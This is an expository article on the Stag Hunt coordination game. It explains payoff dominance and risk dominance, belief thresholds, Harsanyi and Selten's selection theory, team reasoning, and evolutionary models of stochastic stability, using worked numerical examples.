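# Risk dominance and payoff dominance in the Stag Hunt, and what people and AI agents choose

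## The game, its equilibria and the conflict between reward and safety

The Stag Hunt is a game in game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Two players each choose between a joint venture and a safe alternative, without seeing the other's choice. The joint venture gives the best reward, but only if both choose it. Many real situations are roughly like this. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) includes the examples of team work in which one person's effort achieves nothing unless others also make an effort, and the "security dilemma" between states. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) adds bank runs and technologies that need a minimum number of users.

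The Stag Hunt takes its name from a passage in the *Discourse on Inequality* by the eighteenth-century philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. He imagines early humans hunting a deer, each of whom understands that he must keep to his post if the group is to catch it. When a hare runs past one of them, he chases it "without scruple" and, once he has caught it, worries very little about what his companions have lost. Rousseau was writing about people who did not look ahead. As van Damme and Carlsson admit, the hunters in the modern game are different. Its players reason well, and if they give up on the stag, they do so because they are unsure of one another.

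In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001) raises questions that Rousseau left open: how much a hare is worth compared with a share of the deer, how likely a hunting party is to succeed if all its members stay faithful, and whether two hunters might go after the hare. The payoff table below fills these gaps. It gives the row player's payoffs, and the partner faces the same table.

| | Partner plays stag | Partner plays hare |
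|---|---|---|
| **Player plays stag** | R = 1000 | S = 0 |
| **Player plays hare** | T = 800 | P = 800 |

The letters are standard, and the example numbers come from an early experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues. Any table counts as a Stag Hunt if R is larger than both T and P, and P is larger than S. Here T equals P because a hare hunter does equally well whatever the partner does. T could be a little higher than P if two hare hunters get in each other's way, or a little lower if they help each other.

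### Two stable outcomes and a border between them

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. The Stag Hunt has two such combinations here. If both hunters play stag, each gets 1000, and one who switches to hare drops to 800. If both play hare, each gets 800, and one who switches to stag drops to 0. The mismatched outcomes are not equilibria, because the lone stag hunter would gain 800 by switching to hare and the hare hunter would gain 200 by switching to stag.

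The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which both players randomise. A player is willing to randomise only if the two actions have the same expected payoff. Against a partner who plays stag with probability p, stag gives 1000p on average and hare gives 800, so the two are equal when p = 0.8. If each hunter plays stag 80% of the time, neither can do better by changing. However, they choose different actions 32% of the time, and each averages 800, which a hare hunter gets for certain. The equilibrium is also fragile, since stag becomes strictly better if p rises slightly above 0.8 and hare does if p falls slightly below. The 0.8 threshold is useful because it separates beliefs about the partner that favour stag from those that favour hare.

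The border is easy to work out for any payoffs. Stag is worth playing when

pR + (1 − p)S ≥ pT + (1 − p)P,

which rearranges to

p ≥ (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

The right-hand side is the belief threshold, the lowest probability of the partner playing stag at which stag is worth playing. It depends on R − T, which is what a player loses by hunting hare when the partner hunts stag (here 200), and P − S, which is what a player loses by hunting stag when the partner hunts hare (here 800). The threshold is therefore 800/(200 + 800), or 0.8. Multiplying every payoff by ten or adding 500 to each would not change it.

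One minus the threshold is the size of the basin of attraction of stag, or basin of stag for short. Dal Bó and colleagues define it as the highest probability of the partner playing hare at which stag is still worth playing. In the example it is 0.2, so a hunter who sees more than a one-in-five chance of being let down should go for the hare. (The odd name comes from models in which a population drifts toward whichever action pays better. The basin is the range of starting points from which everyone ends up hunting stag.)

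### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Nash's definition gives no reason to expect one equilibrium over the other. Theorists have since proposed stricter definitions, but van Damme and Carlsson point out that both equilibria satisfy all of them, because a player who deviates alone from either one is strictly worse off. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten addressed the problem of choosing between equilibria in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, which is the source of the two criteria that people usually apply to the Stag Hunt.

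A payoff-dominant equilibrium gives every player a higher payoff than any other equilibrium does. Here, each player gets 1000 if both play stag and 800 if both play hare, so the stag equilibrium is payoff-dominant. This is true in every Stag Hunt, because R is larger than P by definition.

The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one that holds up better when players are unsure what their partner will do. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, it is the equilibrium whose action is the better reply to a partner equally likely to choose either action. Against such a partner, stag yields 500 on average and hare yields 800, so the equilibrium in which both players choose hare is risk-dominant.

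The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry writes this test as T + P > R + S, which in the example is 1600 against 1000. Another form multiplies together what the two players would lose by deviating from each equilibrium, and picks the equilibrium with the larger product. The products are 200 × 200 = 40,000 for stag and 800 × 800 = 640,000 for hare. In a symmetric two-player game, all these forms test whether P − S is larger than R − T, or equivalently whether the belief threshold is above one half. Stag is risk-dominant when its basin is larger than one half, and here its basin is only 0.2.

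### When the criteria agree

Risk dominance can favor stag as well as hare, depending partly on S, the payoff for hunting stag alone. If a lone stag hunter finds some lesser game instead of going home with nothing, and the other payoffs stay the same, hunting stag becomes less risky. A large enough increase in S makes stag risk dominant. S doesn't affect payoff dominance, because no one hunts stag alone in either pure-strategy equilibrium.

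| S | Average payoff of stag against a 50–50 partner | Belief threshold | Basin of stag | Risk-dominant action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Hare |
| 400 | 700 | 0.67 | 0.33 | Hare |
| 600 | 800 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |
| 700 | 850 | 0.33 | 0.67 | Stag |

At S = 700, stag is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. Making hares less valuable can also make stag risk-dominant. If a lone stag hunter gets nothing and a hare is worth the same whatever the partner does, the threshold is the value of a hare divided by the value of a stag. Stag is then risk-dominant when hares are "worth less than half a stag" (*Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games*, 2018).

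S can also be lower. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021), a study of software agents that learn by trial and error, fixes R at 2 and both hare payoffs at 1, and sets S at −2, −6 or −10 for "low", "medium" and "high" risk. These payoffs give thresholds of 0.75, 0.875 and about 0.92, so hare is risk-dominant in all three games, including the one labelled "low" risk.

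In a game with S = 700, payoff dominance and risk dominance both select stag, so players who all choose stag give no test of one criterion against the other. Such a test requires a game in which hare is risk-dominant. Most of the earlier laboratory work used such games. Dal Bó and colleagues gathered 18 treatments from eight experiments and found that hare was risk-dominant in 14 of them and stag in only two.

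### Doubt instead of temptation

The Prisoner's Dilemma differs from the Stag Hunt in one inequality, T > R. Defecting pays more whether the partner cooperates or defects, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* divides the incentive to defect into "greed" (T − R) and "fear" (P − S), both of which are positive in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the hunt with payoffs of 1000, 800 and 0, fear is 800 but greed is −200. A hunter who expects the partner to cooperate therefore wants to cooperate too, and the only obstacle is doubt about what the partner will do. If the hunters move in turn and the first visibly takes up a post for the stag, the second's best reply is to join. The first hunter, knowing this, can safely go first. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the second mover would still defect, and the first mover would know that.

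A Prisoner's Dilemma can become a Stag Hunt when it is repeated. Skyrms takes a Prisoner's Dilemma that gives players 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the partner gets 1. After every round there is a 60% chance of another. He allows two strategies: always defect, or cooperate until the partner defects and then defect for good. Two players using the conditional strategy expect a total of 7.5 each, and two constant defectors expect 5 each. When the strategies meet, the defector expects 7 and the other player 4. These are the payoffs of a Stag Hunt, with R = 7.5, T = 7, P = 5 and S = 4, because defecting against a conditional cooperator no longer gives more than cooperating. But the conditional strategy is the better choice only for a player who believes the partner will use it with a probability above two thirds, so constant defection is risk-dominant.

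### What "risky" can mean

People call stag the risky choice, but "risky" can refer to the spread of the payoffs, doubt about what the partner will do, or a player's taste for gambles. Arguments about the game often mix these meanings.

An action can be risk-dominant even if its payoff varies more than the alternative's. Here stag pays 1000 or 0, while hare pays 800 either way. If S, the payoff for hunting stag alone, were 700 instead of 0, stag's payoff would still vary more than hare's, but stag would be risk-dominant. Skyrms distinguishes a pessimist, who looks only at the worst case, from a merely cautious player, who thinks the partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare. In his example, a shared stag pays 4, a hare pays 3 and hunting stag alone pays nothing, so the pessimist and the cautious player both hunt hare. With S = 700, the pessimist would still hunt hare, because 700 is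 less than 800, but the cautious player would hunt stag, which would pay 850 on average.

Strategic uncertainty is economists' term for doubt about what the partner will do. The basic game involves no chance events, so whether hunting stag yields 1000 or 0 depends entirely on the partner's decision. A hunter who was certain of that decision would face no risk, however large the gap between the two payoffs.

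Risk attitude, a player's taste for or dislike of gambles with known odds, also affects the choice. Suppose two hunters both think there is an 85% chance that their partner will play stag. Stag then pays 850 on average, so a hunter who cares only about averages plays it, but one who dislikes gambles may prefer the certain 800 from hare. If this second hunter values an amount of money at its square root, a textbook way to represent moderate risk aversion, the belief threshold rises from 0.8 to about 0.89 and the basin of stag shrinks from 0.2 to about 0.11. Dal Bó and colleagues note that, in general, risk aversion makes the basin smaller.

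Theorists measure payoffs in utility, which already reflects a player's attitude to gambles, but experimenters pay in money or points. A threshold calculated from these payments is exact only for risk-neutral players. A player might choose hare because they doubt their partner will choose stag, because they dislike gambles, or both.

### More than two hunters

Rousseau described a group of hunters, and cooperation can depend on the size of the group. Skyrms quotes David Hume's remark that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, but a thousand people cannot. The example extends to N hunters who choose at the same time. Everyone who hunts stag gets 1000 if at least m of them do so and 0 otherwise, and a hare is still worth 800. As long as m is at least two, there are exactly two equilibria in which nobody randomises, one where everyone hunts stag and one where everyone hunts hare. A split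 is never an equilibrium, because the hare hunters gain by switching if at least m others hunt stag, and the stag hunters gain by switching if fewer than m hunt stag. van Damme and Carlsson prove the same for a broader class of games, in which the payoff of stag can rise step by step with the number of hunters.

A hunter now needs an 80% chance that at least m − 1 of the others will hunt stag. If the hunt requires everybody and the others decide independently, each of them must be about 89% reliable in a party of three and about 98% reliable in a party of ten. If nine companions each decided by tossing a coin, all nine would hunt stag in one hunt out of 512 on average, and stag would average about 2. If a party of ten needs only four stag hunters, at least three of the nine coin-tossers will hunt stag 91% of the time, and stag averages 910 compared with 800 for hare. If the party needs five,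 stag averages 746, which is less than hare.

With more than two players, risk dominance also has no single obvious meaning, because there is more than one way to treat a group's choices as "equally likely". Van Damme and Carlsson compare four selection rules that agree in two-player games. Suppose that three hunters must all cooperate to catch the stag and that failure pays nothing. Each rule picks hare once a hare is worth more than a certain fraction of a share of the stag. That fraction is 0.25 if each of the other hunters tosses a coin, and one third if the number of others hunting stag is equally likely to be none, one or two. It is about 0.38 under Harsanyi and Selten's own procedure. Comparing products of deviation losses gives 0.5, the same as for two players, which van Damme and Carlsson find somewhat counterintuitive. All four rules pick hare when a hare is worth 0.8 of a share,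 but at 0.3 only the coin-toss rule does. The risk-dominant action can also have the smaller basin of attraction, as in an example from *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games*.

Some authors use the name Stag Hunt for a group game with different payoffs. In the version that *Generalized Social Dilemmas* describes, everyone shares the catch, including those who stayed at home, but only the hunters bear a cost. A player may still want to hunt if the party needs exactly one more hunter to succeed. Once enough others are hunting, though, a player can do better by staying at home and still sharing the catch, which creates a temptation not to cooperate, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Van Damme and Carlsson avoid this in their public-goods example by assuming that contributors can exclude everyone else from the benefits.

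## Arguments for choosing the better or the safer equilibrium

Suppose that both hunters are rational, and that their rationality and the payoff table are common knowledge, which means that each hunter knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic equilibrium*, works out what follows from assumptions like these. A rational player chooses only actions that are a best reply to some belief about what the partner will do, so both hunters can rule out all other actions. They can then rule out any action that was a best reply only if the partner might choose an action already ruled out, and repeat this step until no more actions can be removed. Game theorists call the remaining actions rationalizable.

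Eliminating dominated strategies rules out cooperation in the first round in a Prisoner's Dilemma. It rules out nothing in the Stag Hunt, because each action is the best reply to itself. Even when the hunters choose different actions, both can be rational. One hunts stag because he expects the other to join him, while the other expects no such cooperation and hunts hare. The stag hunter then catches nothing, though he made no error of logic.

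An older argument goes a little further. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) traces it to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If there is exactly one rational way to play a game, each player can work out what the other will do and will choose a best reply, so the solution must be a Nash equilibrium. This excludes the mismatches, in which one player chooses stag and the other hare, but only by assuming that a unique solution exists. It also doesn't establish whether that solution is stag or hare.

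### The circularity problem

Many people at first think hunting stag is the obvious choice. They reason that both hunters do better with the stag, that a rational partner will see this and hunt stag, and that the best reply is to do the same.

The flaw is in the step from "can see that" to "will hunt stag". Stag is the better choice only for a hunter who has reason to expect the partner to choose it. The partner, likewise, has a reason to hunt stag only with reason to expect the same of the first hunter, so, as Gold and Colman point out, neither hunter's reasoning can begin. The argument assumes that a rational partner will hunt stag, which is what it had to prove.

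The problem arises even without a safe option like the hare. In a game called Hi-Lo, two players each choose "high" or "low". They get 2 each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low, and nothing if they differ. High is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, and *Strong Stackelberg reasoning in symmetric games* (Pulford, Colman and Lawrence, 2014) cites an experiment in which more than 96% of players coordinated on it. But the argument for high is still circular, because each player can say only that high is best if the other chooses it. The high outcome stands out, but a player who notices this still needs a reason to think that the partner will act on it.

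"A rational partner will hunt hare, so I should too" is circular in the same way, so none of this favours hare. Recommending either action requires a further premise, and the dispute is about which premise to add.

### Risk dominance as a comparison of losses

Harsanyi and Selten, in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, wanted a theory that would pick a single equilibrium in every game without binding agreements. For two players with two actions, they defined risk dominance by the product of deviation losses, the amounts that the players would lose by switching alone. With subscripts for players 1 and 2, stag is risk-dominant when

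(R₁ − T₁)(R₂ − T₂) > (P₁ − S₁)(P₂ − S₂).

In a symmetric game this gives the same answer as asking which action does better against a partner who tosses a coin.

When the players have different payoffs, the coin-toss test can give different results for each player. Suppose a trapper hunts with a novice. Each gets 1000 from a shared stag and nothing from hunting stag alone, but hunting hares is worth 800 to the trapper and 100 to the novice, whatever the other does.

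| | Loss from leaving joint stag | Loss from leaving joint hare | Belief threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapper | 200 | 800 | 0.8 |
| Novice | 900 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Product of losses | 180,000 | 80,000 | |

Against a partner who chose by coin toss, the trapper would hunt hares and the novice would hunt stag. Stag is risk-dominant because it has the larger product of deviation losses: the novice would lose so much by leaving the joint hunt that this outweighs the trapper's caution. By Van Damme's equivalent test, stag is risk-dominant if the two belief thresholds add up to less than one, and here they add up to 0.9. If hares were worth 300 to the novice, the thresholds would add up to 1.1 and hare would be risk-dominant, with a product of 240,000 against 140,000 for stag.

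Multiplying the losses is better than adding them, because the result of adding depends on the units used for each player's payoffs. The sums are 1100 for stag and 900 for hare, which favors stag. If we record the trapper's payoffs in a unit one tenth as large, those numbers become ten times bigger and the sums become 2900 for stag and 8100 for hare. The sums now favor hare, although nothing about the hunt has changed. Both products grow tenfold, so their order stays the same.

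### The axioms behind the product

Harsanyi and Selten also derived the rule from four axioms, which van Damme sets out. In plain words:

- Completeness: in any game of this kind, either one equilibrium risk-dominates the other or neither does.
- Symmetry: if the game treats the players alike and they prefer opposite equilibria, neither equilibrium dominates.
- Best-reply invariance: if every belief calls for the same reply in two games, the verdict is the same in both.
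- Monotonicity: making an equilibrium more attractive to one player, with all other payoffs fixed, never counts against it and breaks a tie in its favour.

The trapper and the novice show how these combine. If hares are worth 200 to the novice, the thresholds are 0.8 and 0.2. Another game has the same thresholds: the players get 1 and 4 in one equilibrium, 4 and 1 in the other, and nothing if they mismatch. Swapping the players in that game just swaps the equilibria, so by symmetry it is a tie. Best replies depend only on the thresholds, so by best-reply invariance the hunt is a tie too. If the novice's payoff from the shared stag then rises from 1000 to 2000, stag becomes risk-dominant by monotonicity. The novice's threshold is now 200/2000, or 0.1, which gives this hunt the same best replies as the one in the table. By best-reply invariance, stag is risk-dominant in that hunt too.

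A defender of payoff dominance has to reject best-reply invariance. Suppose that in the symmetric hunt with payoffs of 1000, 800 and 0, each hunter also gets a bonus of 500 whenever the partner hunts hare. Neither hunter can affect their own bonus, so every best reply stays the same and the threshold is still 0.8. But joint hare now pays each hunter 1300, while joint stag still pays 1000, so payoff dominance switches from stag to hare. Someone who thinks of each hunter as choosing alone against an uncertain partner will see that switch as a mistake, because the bonus gives neither hunter a reason to act differently. The derivation is valid, but it won't persuade those who think a better joint outcome is itself a reason to act, because in their view the axiom ignores relevant information.

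### Where the players' first expectations come from

For larger games, Harsanyi and Selten define risk dominance by modeling how players form expectations. Each hunter starts out unsure which equilibrium is the solution, has some confidence that it is the stag equilibrium, and plans the best reply to that belief. The partner doesn't know how confident the hunter is and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A hunter with a threshold of 0.8 plans to hunt stag only if their confidence is above 0.8, so the partner expects them to hunt stag with probability 0.2.

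In the symmetric hunt, each player therefore expects stag from the other with probability 0.2, well below the 0.8 needed, and both choose hare. In the game between the trapper and the novice, the trapper expects stag with probability 0.9 and the novice expects it with probability 0.2. Both probabilities are high enough, so both players choose stag. In two-player, two-action games, these first plans always agree with the product rule. In larger games, the first plans may not form an equilibrium, and Harsanyi and Selten then adjust plans and expectations step by step until they do.

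Harsanyi and Selten's argument assumes that every degree of confidence is equally likely, and Van Damme and Carlsson find this kind of assumption somewhat ad hoc. Gold and Colman object more strongly to the simple version, in which a player assumes the partner is equally likely to make either choice. If that argument were sound, a partner who reasons could follow it too and would choose its conclusion with certainty, which contradicts the premise that the two choices are equally likely. Harsanyi and Selten's version partly escapes this objection because the even spread is only a starting point for further reasoning, but it still determines where the reasoning ends up. Olcina and Urbano depend less on one special starting point. They begin with imprecise beliefs that satisfy some weak axioms, and for a large class of reasoning processes they also arrive at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

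### Payoff dominance first, then not at all

Harsanyi and Selten developed risk dominance but ranked payoff dominance above it. In their theory, two rational hunters with payoffs of 1000, 800 and 0 hunt the stag. According to Gold and Colman, they reasoned that risk dominance matters only when players are uncertain about one another. If one equilibrium is best for everybody, the choice is obvious, so rational players have no such uncertainty.

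Thomas Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining offers a similar defence. The hunters know that they would agree to hunt the stag if they could meet, so they can reach the same conclusion without meeting. Van Damme and Carlsson reply that this comes close to assuming collective rationality. They test the intuition with a bet that wins you $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and loses you $90,000 if the stranger declines. Accepting together is payoff-dominant, but you need to be 90% confident that the stranger will accept for the bet to be worthwhile. They believe that many people would hesitate even after a chance to talk.

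Harsanyi and Selten knew their ranking was open to question. In their book's postscript, quoted by van Damme, they concede that anyone who considers payoff dominance essential must "explicitly incorporate it into one's concept of rationality". Payoff dominance then becomes an assumption that rational players choose the better equilibrium, so it can't explain why they do. Pulford and colleagues say the principle describes the phenomenon rather than explaining it.

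The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that even an explicit agreement to hunt stag may not be evidence that the hunters will do so, because a hunter can want the partner to hunt stag whatever they plan to do themselves. If an actual agreement gives no grounds for trust, one that the hunters only imagine can hardly provide them. Harsanyi (1995), in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, accepted this argument and gave up the payoff-dominance principle.

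The new theory drops the comparison of payoffs between equilibria. It measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, uses those measures to estimate a theoretical probability for every equilibrium, and selects the most probable one. It also considers all the equilibria together, whereas the 1988 theory compared them in pairs. In games larger than two by two, pairwise comparisons can form a cycle, with A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A. *An axiomatic theory of a risk dominance measure for bipolar games* (Selten, 1995), published in the same journal issue, instead derives a measure of risk dominance from 11 axioms. For two-by-two games, this measure agrees with the product of losses.

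Aumann's argument removed a reason for expecting players to choose stag, but it did not show that rational players would choose hare. Harsanyi's later theory bases its answer on a different premise about incentives.

### Asking what "we" should do

Defenders of the stag can also appeal to team reasoning, a theory that Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed separately (Gold, *Team Reasoning*). A team reasoner asks "What do *we* want, and what is my part in it?", whereas an ordinary player asks what they themselves want and how to get it, given what their partner will do. The team reasoner ranks the possible pairs of actions, finds the best pair, and does their own share. In the symmetric hunt, the pair earns 2000 from joint stag, 1600 from joint hare and 800 from a mismatch, so a team reasoner hunts stag. If it is common knowledge that both hunters reason like this, they avoid the circle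 of predicting each other's predictions, because neither starts from a prediction of the other.

Altruism would not be enough to explain why both hunters should choose stag. Gold and Sugden, in *Theories of Team Agency*, note that an altruist still chooses as an individual, according to her own preferences, even if those preferences take other people into account. Suppose that each hunter values the average of both hunters' payoffs. Each then values joint stag at 1000, joint hare at 800 and a mismatch at 400. The belief threshold for choosing stag falls from 0.8 to 0.4, so stag becomes risk-dominant. But joint hare is still an equilibrium, and each hunter still needs a reason to expect the other to choose stag. In Hi-Lo, where the players' payoffs are always equal, caring about the partner changes nothing. Colman (2007) concludes that payoff dominance requires changing either who does the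 choosing or what counts as rational.

Pulford and colleagues object that this change is too radical. Standard theory assumes that people choose what is best given their own preferences, but team reasoners replace their own payoffs with the group's. When both hunters are certain to think as a team, the objection makes little practical difference because joint stag is also the best outcome for each of them separately, though it matters once they doubt that both will think this way.

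Bacharach allowed for doubt by including a probability, ω, that any given player thinks as a member of the team. Suppose that the team's payoff is the sum of the two hunters' payoffs, and that a partner who doesn't think as a team member hunts hare. If team-minded hunters go for the stag, each can expect their pair to earn 2000ω + 800(1 − ω). If they go for hares, the pair earns 1600. Stag is therefore better for the team when ω is above two thirds. At ω = 0.75, the pair averages 1700 from stag, but the team-minded hunter averages 750, less than the 800 that hares would have given for certain. The partner averages 950. So this hunter has a different aim from the player in the original problem, and expects to earn less by pursuing it. The difference is greater in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Gold and Colman observe that a team reasoner of Bacharach's kind cooperates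 in that game even when certain that the partner will defect, because 5 and 0 add up to more than 1 and 1.

Sugden's team reasoners never knowingly sacrifice their own interests for the team. Cooperation must give every member more than they could have guaranteed themselves alone. *The logic of team reasoning* (Sugden, 2003) also makes acting as a team member conditional on assurance that the others have endorsed the same principle, which a public announcement or an existing convention might supply. These conditions protect the players' individual interests, but the two hunters lacked assurance about each other in the first place. In later work Sugden also accepts conventions that are beneficial without being the best available, so even "low" in Hi-Lo can count as a team solution.

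The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that a theory of rational choice should specify whether the individual or the group ought to do the choosing. Such a theory could make it irrational not to think as a team. Gold and Colman doubt that this is possible, because judging one unit better than the other requires evaluating the results, and the goals used for the evaluation already belong to an individual or to a group. A moral theory could supply neutral goals, but the conclusion would then be that people ought *morally* to think as a team. Team reasoning does establish that hunting stag is rational if both hunters identify with the pair and know this of each other, but they can't tell from the payoff table whether that condition holds.

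Pulford and colleagues defend a way to justify choosing stag without appealing to collective payoffs. In strong Stackelberg reasoning, a player chooses as though the partner could foresee the choice and make the best reply. The partner would answer stag with stag, for a payoff of 1000, and hare with hare, for 800, so the player picks stag. This method selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium in every two-player game that has one best outcome for both players. Its weakness is that the partner can't see the choice in the actual game. Pulford and colleagues present the assumption as a mental shortcut that people may use without having to believe it.

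### The case for assuming the worst

The maximin argument for hunting hare avoids the circularity because it doesn't require predicting what the partner will do. A player who follows maximin, like Skyrms's pessimist, chooses the action whose worst payoff is highest, which in the symmetric Stag Hunt is hare.

Risk dominance gives the same answer here, and it is easy to run the two together. But maximin takes no account of R, the reward for hunting stag together. Keep R at 1000 and S at 0, and vary the value of a hare:

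| Value of a hare | Belief threshold | Risk-dominant action | Maximin action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | Stag | Hare |
| 300 | 0.30 | Stag | Hare |
| 800 | 0.80 | Hare | Hare |

In the top row, a maximin player who is 98% sure of the partner still gives up a probable 1000 for a certain 10.

Whenever maximin and risk dominance disagree, maximin selects hare and risk dominance selects stag. Maximin selects stag only if the payoff from hunting hare against a stag hunter (T) is lower than the payoff from hunting stag alone (S). Since R is above P in every Stag Hunt, R − T is then larger than P − S, so stag is also risk-dominant.

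Maximin makes most sense in strictly competitive games, for which von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out what a player can secure whatever the rival does. In those games one side's loss is the other's gain, so the opponent has every reason to bring about the worst case. A hunting partner has no such motive, since deserting someone who hunts stag lowers the deserter's own payoff by 200. If going home with nothing would be a disaster for a hunter, payoffs that measure utility should already reflect that. Suppose a hare is worth 300 and hunger lowers the true value of S from 0 to −1000. The belief threshold then rises from 0.3 to 0.65, and hare becomes risk-dominant without any special rule for the worst case.

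## How repeated adjustment and small doubts select an equilibrium

Hunters who can't reason their way to an equilibrium may still reach one gradually. In the early 1990s, economists began to model populations whose members play the same game repeatedly, respond to what others have done, and occasionally make mistakes. The players in Young (1993), *The Evolution of Conventions*, have no common knowledge and only incomplete information about past play. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob published a similar model in the same year.

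### Counting the mistakes

*Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) surveys these models and sets out a simple version of the one by Kandori and colleagues. Suppose ten hunters each meet all the others in every round. In each round, some of them reconsider and choose the best reply to what the other nine are currently doing, without trying to predict what anyone will do next.

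Hunting stag pays 1000 if the other hunter also hunts stag and 0 if not, while hunting hare always pays 800. Stag therefore averages 889 if eight of the other nine hunt stag, and 778 if seven do, so a hunter who reconsiders chooses stag only if at least eight others are hunting it. Without mistakes, the group ends up all hunting stag or all hunting hare, depending on where it started, and stays there.

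Suppose that in each round every hunter has a small probability ε of doing the opposite of what the rule prescribes. If all ten hunt stag and one slips, the other nine each still see eight other stag hunters, so they keep hunting stag. If two slip, the outcome depends on who reconsiders first. The eight remaining stag hunters each see only seven others and want to switch to hare, while the two who slipped each see eight and want to switch back. If one of the eight reconsiders first, only seven stag hunters are left, hunting stag is no longer worthwhile for anyone, and the whole group switches to hare. If one of the two reconsiders first, the group returns to stag.

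A group that all hunts hare has to reach the same tipping point from the other side, which takes eight mistakes. The difference between two and eight matters enormously when mistakes are rare:

| Chance that a hunter slips | Exactly two of ten slip in the same round | Exactly eight of ten slip in the same round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Once in about 5 rounds | Once in about 2.7 million rounds |
| 1% | Once in about 240 rounds | Once in about 230 trillion rounds |

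The first event has a probability roughly proportional to ε², and the second to ε⁸. The share of time the group spends hunting stag is therefore roughly proportional to ε⁶, which goes to zero as mistakes become rarer. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the group still spends a positive share of its time there in this limit, so only joint hare is stochastically stable here.

For the population to leave joint stag, a fraction about equal to the basin of stag must choose hare by mistake, and for it to leave joint hare, a fraction about equal to one minus that basin must choose stag by mistake. Hare therefore prevails when the basin of stag is below one half, which is also when hare is risk-dominant. If hunting stag alone paid 700, leaving joint stag would require mistakes by about two thirds of a large population and leaving joint hare by only one third, so stag would prevail. How much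 better joint stag is than joint hare has no separate effect. *Coalitional stochastic stability* notes that Young's model also selects the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-by-two games.

### The wait, and how neighbours shorten it

The stochastically stable outcome can take a very long time to appear. In a population of 100, it takes 20 simultaneous mistakes to move everyone from stag to hare, and 80 to move them back. If each hunter makes a mistake 1% of the time, exactly 20 of them will do so in the same round about once in 40 billion billion rounds. Hare is still stochastically stable, but a population that starts with stag will in practice keep hunting stag. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concludes that history largely determines play in large populations where anyone may meet anyone.

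The group can switch from stag to hare much faster if people play only with their neighbours. Suppose the 100 hunters stand in a circle and each plays only with the two people beside them. A hunter with one neighbour hunting stag and one hunting hare averages 500 from stag, so hare is better. If two adjacent hunters slip, each has a hare-hunting neighbour, so neither goes back, and the stag hunters on either side of them want to switch. If everyone reconsiders in every round, the patch of hare hunters grows by two per round and covers the circle in 49 rounds. With a 1% chance of a slip, some adjacent pair slips together about once in 100 rounds.

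Moving from hare to stag is much harder. A hare hunter switches to stag only if both neighbours hunt it, so two adjacent hare hunters never switch. Stag can take over only after mistakes have broken up every such pair, which takes at least 50 mistakes. Weidenholzer points out that when hare spreads by contagion, the speed of convergence does not depend on the size of the population. *Building Stable Conventions* reports more generally that, on any network, everyone playing the risk-dominant action is stochastically stable if players make best replies and all mistakes are equally likely.

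Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus (1998), in *Coordination and local interaction*, ran a similar laboratory experiment with a three-player game that had a payoff-dominant and a risk-dominant equilibrium. People in fixed groups quickly settled on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, while people who played with their neighbours around a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant one. A follow-up, *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures*, again found less payoff-dominant play on a circle than in closed groups, and the number of neighbours made no difference in the long run. This fits the contagion explanation, because hare hunting cannot spread into a closed group from outside.

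Contagion also depends on people staying put. Weidenholzer describes models in which players can choose where to play as well as what to play. A stag hunter who meets a hare hunter can then move away instead of switching to hare, and the places where people hunt hare gradually empty. If some players can't move, the two conventions may coexist.

### When players copy success

To choose a best reply, a player must know the payoffs and work out which action does better. Many people may instead copy whoever seems to be doing well, which can reverse the result.

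In Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, players meet in random pairs and move toward the action that actually earned more on average. Suppose 20 hunters all hunt hare and earn 800 each. If two of them hunt stag by mistake and happen to meet, they earn 1000 each. Nobody else hunted stag that round, so stag has the higher average payoff and everyone who reconsiders switches to it. Two mistakes and a lucky pairing are therefore enough to move the population away from hare, however large it is.

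It takes more mistakes to move the population away from stag than away from hare. In a population of 20, if three players hunt hare by mistake and each meets a stag hunter, they earn 800, but the 17 stag hunters still average 824 because 14 of them met one another. With four hare hunters, the stag average can fall to 750, which is below 800, so leaving stag takes four mistakes. That number grows with the population. Robson and Vega-Redondo prove that the payoff-dominant equilibrium prevails in symmetric two-by-two coordination games as mistakes become rare, and that the population reaches it relatively fast.

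The imitators do not allow for luck. A player making a best reply would notice that a stag hunter in a population of hare hunters will nearly always be paired with a hare hunter, whereas an imitator sees only that two people hunted stag and did well. Group size also matters. With only ten hunters, it takes two mistakes to leave either equilibrium, so counting mistakes doesn't determine which one is selected. Miękisz's *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players* likewise finds that long-run behaviour depends on the population's size and on how often its members make mistakes.

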